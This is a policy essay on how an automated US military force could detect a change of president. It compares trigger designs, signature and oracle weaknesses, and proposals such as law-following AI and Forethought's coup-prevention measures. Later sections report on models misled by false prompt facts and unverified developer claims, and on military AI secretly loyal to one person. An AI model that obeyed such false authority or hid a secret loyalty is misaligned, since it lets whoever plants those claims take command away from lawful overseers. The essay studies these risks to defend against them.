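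| When the new codes start | Oath at 11:48, as in 2021 | Oath just after noon, as in 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the oath | Two people have working codes for 12 minutes | Nobody has working codes for a few minutes |
| At noon | One person has working codes throughout | One person has working codes throughout |

Activating the codes at noon would match the Constitution. The reporters may have treated the oath and noon as the same moment, and the public accounts do not show which rule the military follows.

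### Who decides whose card it is

Somebody had to prepare Biden's card before noon, when everyone in the military still answered to Trump. The Pentagon did not publicly discuss its preparations, and Biden's transition team referred questions to the outgoing administration. The published accounts of the handover leave out several things:

- who decides that a card should go to a particular person
- what evidence that official relies on
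- whether the old codes lapse automatically
- who would get a card if two people claimed the presidency

In 2021 the officials who made that decision could rely on Congress's count, which had finished two weeks earlier, and on the Joint Chiefs' later message telling the whole force that Biden would be the next commander in chief. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone enters a certificate into the system. People work out who won and load the answer beforehand, so the nuclear forces only have to recognise a code.

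This division of labour is sensible when a decision may have to be made within minutes. But a working code proves only that its holder has a valid card. If the people who issue the cards were mistaken or disloyal, officers further down the chain of command would see nothing wrong.

Those people also could not lawfully withhold the codes from a sitting president they distrusted. After the attack on the Capitol, Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Milley to discuss safeguards against Trump ordering a nuclear strike, but Milley made no commitment. According to the NZ Herald, removing Trump from the nuclear chain of command would have been illegal unless the cabinet had invoked the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which covers a president who is unable to serve, or the Senate had convicted him after his impeachment.

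Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, had told reporters on 5 January that he would follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones. He called the question of who has the authority to order a strike "a political question".

### Whose orders count under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), has no counterpart to the president's card. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone activates it.

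Designers must make such weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive's glossary does not define a commander, and neither its policy section nor its definitions mention the president, elections or a change of administration. Its closest provision requires anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity to guard against interference by "unauthorized parties", but the directive has no rule for working out who is authorised.

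Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military uses it. At the first review they verify seven things, including the weapon's safety features, its testing plans and a preliminary legal review. None of the seven covers whose orders the weapon accepts or how to update the list of authorised people.

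That omission makes sense for the weapons the military has now. A drone operator has the same commanding officer at 12:01 p.m. on 20 January as at 11:59 a.m. The change of president affects only the top of the chain of command, where people learn of it and pass the new president's orders down as usual. The drone therefore has to recognise its operator but not the president.

If machines replaced the operator, the commanding officer and the staff above them, however, some machine would eventually take its orders directly from a person whose office changes hands on 20 January. The directive might not cover that machine. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so software that only checked and relayed orders could fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from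 finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition.

### The 2026 rewrite and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision before. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and a November paper, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had met it.

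Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the speed of the rewrite. A week after the order, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less room for their own judgment (Gallego, 2026).

NSPM-11 comes closer than the directive to addressing who commands. It requires new AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. "Succession" here seems to mean the line from senior to junior, not from one president to the next. The introduction traces the chain back to "our democratic process", but the memorandum does not explain how the person at the top is designated or how a machine should identify that person.

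The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a vendor from in effect choosing the commander in chief by switching off a force it believes is taking orders from the wrong person. It also leaves the government in sole control of the list of authorised people, and until noon on 20 January that means the incumbent's administration.

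The executive branch can change all these rules by itself. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, notes that autonomous weapons are subject only to a Pentagon directive, which the department could rescind at any time. A president running for re-election could have the rules rewritten before the vote.

A statute would be harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June, would put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require:

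- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- records of how the system selected its targets
- a central collection of data on failures and near misses

The bill would also bar using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so the president's card would remain part of a system run by people. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing separate versions from the full House and the Senate committee. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill. The provisions that the Arms Control Association describes cover how much control people have over a weapon, but not which people should have that control.

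The Pentagon is planning a headquarters for autonomous forces. In a speech on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Like the existing commands, it would have a human commander, who could learn who the president is in the same way as any other officer, and the machines under that commander still would not have to learn it themselves.

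### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Another dispute in 2026 was about whether a company that supplies an AI system may limit how the military uses it. Early in the year, the Pentagon moved to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

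The military was reportedly already relying on Claude. According to Forethought, reports linked Claude to the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to choosing targets in the fighting with Iran.

The two sides also lacked a shared vocabulary. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapon systems, but it has no category called "fully autonomous".

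NSPM-11 then backed the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it covers only repeated conduct.

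The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a private company should not decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. But "any lawful use" does not specify who judges what is lawful, and in practice that would usually be government lawyers who answer to the incumbent. The phrase helps even less when two people claim to be president, because the same order could be lawful from one and unlawful from the other. The safeguards Anthropic defended did not address that problem either, since they limited what the military could do with the models and not who could give the orders.

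### Spreading control over many people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the danger that machines might obey a president too readily. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Replacing them with machines could remove that obstacle. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state insists that the army's new robots obey him because he is commander in chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, without making clear which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders.

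Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. They write that today's military systems follow instructions and leave legal compliance to human operators, so this would be a large change. An AI system would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a military leader insisted it was legal. They concede that people may not trust machines with such judgments, and that leaders could use AI to write persuasive legal justifications for a coup.

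They also want to prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggest two ways to do it:

- Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates.
- A large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

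More tentatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. They also propose a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

Requiring several approvals is the opposite of the nuclear arrangement, in which one person's order is enough. It would have to be compatible with Article II, which gives command to a single president. Its effectiveness would also depend on who appoints the approvers. If an order needs three approvals from a panel of five, a president who can replace panel members at will needs to find only three compliant people.

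Neither the report's list of proposed rules nor the appendix that expands on it covers a change of president. In an ordinary year, a system that followed the law would stop obeying the outgoing president at noon on January 20, if its developers had included the Twentieth Amendment in its rules and someone had told it who won. Keeping junior officers in charge of small groups of machines would make the change easier, because most of the machines would take orders from people who stay in their posts.

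The harder case is a disagreement about the law itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that it is unclear how AI systems should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims. They consider three approaches and find a serious problem with each:

| How the AI would settle an unclear case | Their objection |
| --- | --- |
| Work out what the authors of the rule or law intended | The authors could have intentions that no other reader can see, which would give them too much power |
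| Predict how an appointed committee, similar to a court, would rule | The committee could use its position to stage a coup |
| Decide for itself which reading of the text is reasonable | Someone could exploit a loophole that nobody had anticipated |

One variant of the committee approach is to predict what its members would decide if they were acting in good faith. The paper describes this as more promising but less well defined. Its strongest recommendation is an enormous effort to find unusual cases and test AI systems on them before deployment. Two people claiming the presidency would be an obvious case to include. Tests could show which claimant a system obeyed, but someone would still have to decide which one it should obey.

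Recent events have weakened one part of their case. They argued in 2025 that some safeguards would be hard to remove, partly because governments cannot change an AI company's terms of service on their own. A year later the Pentagon demanded such changes and took action against Anthropic, which refused. A supplier can thus hold out, but a government can end the contract and look for a more willing supplier.

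### AI that refuses illegal orders

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a fuller version of the duty to obey the law, called "law-following AI". An agent would serve the person it works for but refuse to break the law for them. Forethought supports developing the idea for government systems. It points out that several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and that their refusal probably prevented something worse.

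This proposal addresses a weakness in any system that checks only who gives an order. The draft order of December 2020 to seize voting machines would have come from the lawful commander in chief, so it would have passed an identity check. A law-following agent might have refused it because of its content.

Forethought lists three open questions about the idea. Developers would have to decide which laws the agent must follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. Lawmakers would have to decide where to require such agents.

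The proposal covers a change of president only if the laws it includes settle who is in command. An agent that had to follow only criminal law and the law of war would check the target and method of an attack but take its commander's identity as given. If a former president ordered a squadron to move to another base on 21 January, the agent would find nothing illegal in the move itself. To refuse the order, it would also need to apply the constitutional rules on terms of office and succession, and to know who was in command under them.

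Forethought also mentions a more modest rule that government AI must not help anyone undermine the constitutional order. It admits that this would be hard to assess. In a disputed succession, each side would probably accuse the other of undermining it.

Forethought also suggests that the government keep thorough logs of its use of AI as federal records, and have software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Those bodies would then have evidence of who had given an order, although perhaps only after the machines had carried it out.

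### Registered machines and delegated credentials

Blycha and colleagues propose the design that most resembles the president's card. Theirs is a general scheme for AI agents in business and government, and its defence chapter follows Australian military policy. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The defence organisation enters each machine in an independent registry, which records the organisation as legally responsible for it.
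2. Officers write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as clauses that software can check.
3. An officer delegates authority to the machine through a digital credential. The machine can pass authority on to others, such as the members of a drone swarm, but each step can only narrow it.
4. Before the machine acts, a separate control tests the action against the clauses. It allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a named commander.
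5. The scheme logs the result, so that investigators can later trace the action to an officer.
6. If someone revokes a credential, every credential derived from it stops working too.

For some kinds of attack, the scheme can also require several officers to agree. Each officer has a separate control that holds part of a credential, and the parts work only when enough officers have approved the attack. This is a technical version of the shared approval that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want, and it would stop one compromised component from authorising force on its own.

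The paper also explains how to withdraw authority from a machine that is out of contact, using the example of a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone carries its clauses on board, so its hardware can block a forbidden manoeuvre without a radio link. If a commander revokes the mission while the link is down, the revocation takes effect when contact returns. The drone's authority also expires automatically at limits set in the mission plan, such as a set period or area.

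These ideas are detailed but still far from a working military system. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Their open questions include who should govern the registry, what attacks the scheme must withstand and whether it works in practice. The question of who governs the registry matters most for command, because someone who could alter it might be able to change whose orders the machines accept.

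The scheme covers a change of officers but not a change of president. When one accountable officer takes over from another, the organisation makes a formal amendment and the system records it, which would suit one colonel replacing another. The defence chapter lists nine risks, from captured drones to machines that copy themselves, but not a change of national leader.

The Constitution passes command to a new president automatically. If the same method were applied to the presidency and the machines needed a signed amendment naming the new president, whoever had to sign it could delay the transfer in practice, even though it had already taken effect in law. A credential that expired at noon would remove the outgoing president without anyone having to act, but someone would still have to issue the new president's credential and decide what counted as proof of who had won.

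## Which weaknesses an automated force tied to certification would inherit

None of the published proposals for military AI specifies how machines should detect that the presidency has changed hands. Engineers building an automated force would have to choose a trigger, the information that makes the machines accept orders from a new commander in chief. Four triggers look practical, and one of them resembles the nuclear codes, but nobody has built or tested any of them for a whole automated force. The judgements below about how each would fail are therefore inferences from election law, the events of 2020–21 and automated systems in other fields.

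### Four triggers

A force that switched to the winner in December or early January would abandon its lawful commander. All four designs therefore keep the incumbent in command until noon on 20 January, and differ only in how the machines find out who comes next:

- State certificates: the machines read each state's certificate of ascertainment and certificate of vote, add up the electoral votes, and accept whoever has a majority.
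- Joint session: the machines accept the person whom the vice president announces as the winner after Congress has counted the votes.
- Clock and credential: the incumbent's credential expires at noon and a new one starts to work, which officials have issued beforehand to the person they believe won. The machines check the credential and never see an election result.
- Several institutions: the machines accept a person only if different bodies support the same one. The version here uses the states, the courts and Congress, which the Joint Chiefs cited in January 2021. Courts do not declare winners, so they count as agreeing if no court order contradicts the result.

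In 2020–21, the triggers would have pointed to these successors:

| Date | State certificates | Joint session | Clock and credential | Several institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November 2020 | No result | No result | Not public | No agreement |
| 15 December 2020 | Biden, 306 to 232 | No result | Not public | No agreement, because Congress had not counted |
| 6 January 2021, 3 p.m. | Biden | No result, because the attack had stopped the count | Not public | No agreement |
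| 7 January, 4 a.m. | Biden | Biden | Not public | Biden |
| 20 January, 12:01 p.m. | Biden | Biden | Biden | Biden |

All four had identified Biden by noon on 20 January, so the 2020 election does not show which is safest. But small programming choices could have changed some of the answers. The parliamentarians ignored papers without a governor's certificate attached. If the machines had instead accepted every paper presented as a record of electoral votes, they would have found two sets from seven states. If they had then set aside both sets from each of those states, no candidate would have had 270 electoral votes.

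The institutions trigger depends on which institutions are on its list. If the list had included the Justice Department and Jeffrey Clark's superiors had sent his draft letter about "significant concerns," the letter could have blocked agreement. A stricter condition for the courts, such as requiring every lawsuit to have ended, would let anyone delay the transfer by filing another one.

### How each trigger would fail

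The next table compares an automated force with today's human one. "Inherited" means the machines would be about as exposed as people are now. "Made worse" means automation would make the failure more likely or more harmful. "New" means the danger hardly exists while officers recognise the president for themselves.

| Failure | State certificates | Joint session | Clock and credential | Several institutions |
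| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A forged certificate | Removed if governors sign digitally, but stolen keys are a new risk | Inherited, though congressional staff check the papers | Removed, but a stolen credential is a new risk | Removed |
| A genuine certificate for the loser | Made worse | Inherited | Inherited | Partly removed, if a court or Congress objects |
| Two people claiming to be governor | Made worse | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
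| A correction that comes too late | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited | Made worse |
| No result by noon | Made worse | Made worse | Inherited | Made worse |
| An incumbent who uses the force against the certifiers | Made worse | Made worse | Made worse | Made worse |

A false certificate does the most damage under the state-certificate trigger because the machines don't check what Congress decides about the votes. If both houses struck a state's votes as not "regularly given" and the House then chose a president, the machines would still obey the candidate with the most certified votes. The armed forces and Congress would then have different presidents, even though every machine had worked as designed.

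Late corrections are a problem for every trigger because the law has a cut-off. Hawaii's 1960 recount would have finished too late under the 2022 Act, and a machine that followed the Act would accept the uncorrected result. Under the institutions trigger, if a federal court contradicted the count on 15 January, the three bodies would no longer agree and the machines would have no new commander at noon on 20 January, although the law would probably still treat the announced winner as president.

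When there is no result by noon, a human force can carry on under officers the troops already know, but engineers would have to decide in advance what machines without a commander do. If the machines stop, the country may be undefended. If they continue with their last orders, an order the outgoing president gives at 11:59 could stay in effect for weeks. If they accept an acting president, they need evidence that this person has qualified. The credential trigger works better here because officials can issue a credential to the acting president, although they must still determine who that is.

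### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are the obvious defence against forged certificates. A governor would hold a secret key, which software would use to produce a signature that fits only one document. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the holder of the secret key had signed that document and that nobody had changed it since.

The 2022 Act seems to allow this. Each state already chooses its own security feature. According to the text on FindLaw, the governor must send the certificate to the Archivist "by the most expeditious method available", which could probably be electronic.

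If governors signed their certificates digitally, machines could immediately reject a forgery. They would be no better protected against a governor who signed for the loser, because a digital signature can't show whether the certificate matches the ballots. Hawaii's two conflicting certificates of 1960–61, for example, were both genuine.

Blockchain designers have struggled with the same gap since the early days of Bitcoin. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep synchronized, and programs on it can move money automatically when a condition is met. The computers can check one another's calculations but not events in the outside world, so they depend on an "oracle", a person or service that reports what happened. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) describes this dependence as more a problem of knowledge than of technology.

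An early oracle service called Oraclize offered cryptographic proof that nobody had altered its data on the way from the source, but, as Caldarelli points out, it could not prove that the data were true. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) makes the same distinction between data that are wrong at the source and failures in transmission. Better signatures on election certificates help only with failures in transmission.

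Caldarelli gives a university certificate as an example of a signature that works well. Anyone can put a false MIT certificate on a blockchain, but only MIT can add MIT's signature, so employers can spot the fake. MIT could in principle sign a false certificate itself, but Caldarelli considers this laughable. The comparison with governors fails here because a university gains almost nothing from one false degree, whereas a governor's signature could decide the presidency in favour of the governor's own party.

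A machine could independently check the totals on a certificate against the counties' published returns. Like a judge making the same comparison, it would catch a plainly false total but could not settle a dispute over which ballots were lawful, such as the one in North Carolina.

### Whose key counts

Digital signatures would not have settled Louisiana's dispute of 1876 either, when William Kellogg and John McEnery both claimed to be governor. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a paper on blockchains in accounting, notes that people may be able to trace data to a signature but not trace the signature to anyone accountable for it. If Kellogg and McEnery had each held a key that produced valid signatures, an automated force would have needed a list of real governors' keys.

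Whoever kept that list would in effect choose the president. If the Pentagon kept it, people who work for the incumbent would make the decision. The state-certificate trigger makes this failure worse because it moves a political judgement from Congress, which debates in public, to a database administrator.

Blycha and colleagues find a similar gap in the protocols that AI agents use to identify themselves. The protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not "whether that authority was validly granted".

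The mathematics behind signatures can also fail. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the kind of signature a governor would use.

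Newer schemes can have flaws too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use.

Weapons can stay in service for decades, so an automated force would need a way to replace its keys and signature schemes. That mechanism would let anyone who can send the machines a new list of trusted keys change their commander without forging a certificate. Freezing the list between election day and the inauguration would limit the danger, but if researchers found a flaw in the signature scheme during the freeze, the force would have to keep using it until the freeze ended.

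### Contracts on Venezuela's election

Prediction markets, where people bet on events through contracts that pay out automatically under a written rule, have already had to handle a disputed presidential election. Venezuela voted on 28 July 2024, and its electoral council, the CNE, declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won. The opposition published tally sheets from polling stations that gave Edmundo González about 70 percent of the vote, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA. The Venezuelan news site CriptoNoticias reported that the opposition claimed to have more than 83 percent of all tally sheets.

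The council never released its own sheets. The country's supreme court ruled for Maduro on 22 August and called the opposition's sheets fake. The Carter Center (2025), which had sent observers, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic.

A LessWrong post, *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, compares how three markets had written their rules:

| Market | Source named in the rule | Winner |
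| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold | The CNE's declaration | Maduro, under the rule's wording |
| Metaculus | Official results "or other credible sources" | Maduro |
| Polymarket | Official information as the "primary" source, though a consensus of credible reporting would "also suffice" | González |

Polymarket's contract had attracted about $6 million. *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous article on the cryptocurrency site Rekt, reports that after the official announcement the contract's price implied a 95 percent chance that Maduro would count as the winner. People who hold tokens in UMA, the oracle service that Polymarket uses, then voted on the result, and on 5 August they chose González.

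Manifold's rule was the clearest, and it made the contract depend entirely on an institution that the incumbent controlled. Polymarket's looser rule led to the more credible answer, but only because the token holders could set aside the official result. An army that followed their decision would have obeyed a man who did not hold the office. Some traders also thought the token holders' vote had broken the contract's rule.

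The Venezuelan case counts especially strongly against the institutions trigger. The electoral council and the supreme court agreed, so a machine that required both would have accepted Maduro with more apparent support than the council alone could provide. The LessWrong post predicted that official sources would agree because Venezuela was "sufficiently dictatorial". Caldarelli describes a related weakness in oracles that combine several reporters, where the reporters can collude or one person can pose as many. Requiring agreement among institutions adds protection only if different people control them.

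The United States has more independent institutions, and Polymarket relied on three private ones to settle its contract on the 2024 US election. The contract would pay out once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all named the same winner. Lake (2024) reported in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* that if the three outlets disagreed, traders would have to wait for the inauguration. An army cannot safely wait in the same way, because its own behaviour may determine who is able to take office.

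### What an attacker stands to gain

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to stop people from manipulating such contracts. It argues that when a vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, leaving nothing independent to check it against. In March 2025, for example, UMA's voters accepted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although no qualifying agreement existed. About $7 million had been traded on that contract.

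An attacker can profit by buying shares in the losing outcome for almost nothing and then getting the voters to declare it the winner. Liu and colleagues want voters to put up enough money that anyone who corrupts a result would lose at least as much as they could gain. They also propose a second, more trusted review when somebody challenges the vote.

Their condition can be met for a bet because the amount at stake is known. Command of the armed forces can't be valued in money, and no deposit from a governor could match it. Existing penalties are also far too small. Today a governor who signs a false certificate risks prison and gains at most a strong position in a dispute, where courts, Congress and officers may still resist. If the same signature also gave control of an army, the governor would stand to gain far more for the same penalty.

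A second review also takes time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) says a UMA dispute vote takes 48 to 96 hours. It describes a general trade-off in which automation is fast but fails on unusual cases, while human arbitration is slow but can handle ambiguity. A four-day wait does little harm to traders but could do great harm to a country with no agreed commander.

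Better drafting may not prevent disputes, because they are hard to foresee from a rule's wording, as the drafters of the 1887 Act found. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of which had led to a dispute. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation.

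### Letting the machines judge

Engineers could let machines work out who is president, as people do, instead of giving them a formal trigger. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. Programmers would not have to reduce the law to a short list of coded rules. An AI could read the Twentieth Amendment, look up new court decisions, and consult lawyers in hard cases.

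Wen and colleagues offer some support for this. They also gave five AI models 259 disputed contracts and let them search for information published before UMA's vote. The models' answers matched the final results in 71 to 90 percent of cases. This measures agreement with the token holders, who are sometimes wrong. Consistency matters more for an army. When asked each question three times, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times in only 64 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for Qwen Max. These models are now old, but if even a few percent of machines identified a different person as president, the force would be divided.

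Models can also be wrong about events after their training. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Maduro. Hours later, ChatGPT told a Wired journalist that this had not happened, and Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that he was still Venezuela's president. ChatGPT answered correctly two days later, after searching the web, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), which blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Google's model and Claude did not make the mistake.

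An earlier test, *RealFactBench* (2025), found that GPT-4o's accuracy in checking claims fell from 70 percent to 49 percent for claims about events after its training. The same difficulty would arise at every change of president. A model that finished training before noon on 20 January would have learned that the outgoing president was in office, which would no longer be true after noon.

Officials could tell the machines about the new president in their instructions, but a false statement could arrive by the same route. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes small models that researchers had trained to accept facts stated in their prompts. The models then relied on false facts in tasks such as fixing code and giving advice. In one example, a model invented supporting authority for the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. A machine that accepted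 a false statement about who is president might likewise treat the real president as the previous one.

Official-looking references can mislead models too. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models with more than 220,000 prompts and found that adding citations, real or invented, made all seven produce more false statements. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

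Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested a claim of authority by telling ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama, without evidence, that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the claim at first, but Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted it later in the conversation, still without outside proof. Their mistake gave the user no additional access. Qwen and Mistral said the user had no new privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets.

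Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity must come from a separate security component, not from the conversation. The experiment was small, and none of these tests used a military system or made a model choose between two people claiming the same office. The results still support using a credential rather than letting a language model judge who someone is, but a credential does not help with the earlier decision about who should receive it.

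### The case for a formal trigger

A formal trigger can be made public and fixed in advance, so both parties could examine it in 2027, before either knows who will win in 2028. Everyone could then predict whom the machines would obey, so a defeated incumbent would have no reason to spend the last weeks of the term seeking generals' support.

A fixed rule also keeps the choice of president away from people who have no right to make it. An army doctor who doubted Barack Obama's eligibility went to prison for acting on that doubt. A machine free to judge might reach such a view because of how a company had trained it, and thousands of copies could reach it at once. A programmer's politics would have less influence under a fixed rule, although somebody still has to write the rule.

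People are not reliable judges of disputed elections either, as the party-line votes of the Electoral Commission in 1877 suggest. Soldiers also come from a public that may doubt the result, and those who believe the winner cheated might refuse lawful orders from the new president.

The automatic expiry of the president's credential may be the most valuable part of any formal design. A defeated incumbent who wants to stay in power needs the armed forces to keep obeying after noon on January 20, when the term ends. If every machine dropped the old credential at that moment, the incumbent could not keep control of the force by persuasion or delay. A human army has no equivalent safeguard, because its officers might keep obeying out of loyalty or confusion.

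### The case against

The noon deadline on 20 January gives no protection before it passes, while the incumbent has both command and a motive to change the result. Suppose an incumbent has lost by 270 electoral votes to 268. In November the incumbent orders machines to seize the ballots in a ten-vote state that the opponent carried, so the governor cannot certify anyone. The total number of electoral votes falls, as it does when a governor refuses to certify, and the incumbent wins by 268 to 260. Congress announces the result, and at noon on 20 January the machines apply their rule correctly and accept the incumbent for another term.

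This is why the last row of the failure table has the same mark in every column. Human soldiers could refuse to seize the ballots, and a president who expected refusals might never give the order. An incumbent would not have to control every machine. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

The institutions trigger offers some protection here because the incumbent would have to coerce more people. The credential trigger may offer the least, because the officials who issue the new credential serve the incumbent until noon on Inauguration Day. A president could replace them with loyalists without having to tamper with any ballots.

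A formal trigger would also remove some of the delay that people introduce. If two people who both claimed to be president gave orders at 12:01, a human commander could ask for legal advice, call other commanders or simply move slowly. A machine could carry out an order within seconds, while courts have needed days to settle even easy disputes over certification.

This argument has two limits. Every trigger considered here waits until noon on 20 January, so there is still time for recounts and lawsuits. Delay can also help the wrong side, for instance if officers hesitate to obey a new president who won fairly. But the machines still remove the chance for someone to stop a clearly wrong order, and the attempt to overturn the 2020 election failed partly because many people took such chances.

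No trigger would help if the machines were secretly loyal to someone. Forethought warns that developers could build military AI that passes its tests and later secretly obeys that person. Such a machine might accept the right credential for years, then ignore it when it mattered. Forethought recommends buying military systems from several independent suppliers so that one compromised developer could not control the whole force.

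### Combining the triggers

The four triggers have different weaknesses, so a combination would probably be safer than any one of them. The joint session could supply the new commander's name, because its announcement is public and the law already recognises it. The incumbent's credential could expire at a set time, without anyone's consent. The system could then require several officials, from both parties and more than one branch of government, to approve the new credential, and publish who agreed.

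This arrangement would prevent a governor or Pentagon official from handing over the force alone. But a few officials could block a lawful president by withholding their approval. Requiring fewer approvals would make it harder to block a lawful president but easier to capture the force, and no number solves both problems.

The danger before noon on Inauguration Day requires a separate rule about what the machines may do, whoever gives the order. The rule could bar them from entering an election office, seizing ballots, or moving against a state capitol or Congress between election day and the inauguration. A flat ban would be easier to test than a general duty to follow the law, but if it had applied to the National Guard, it would have stopped the Guard from helping to clear the Capitol on 6 January 2021. People could still do that work if the country had kept enough of them in uniform.
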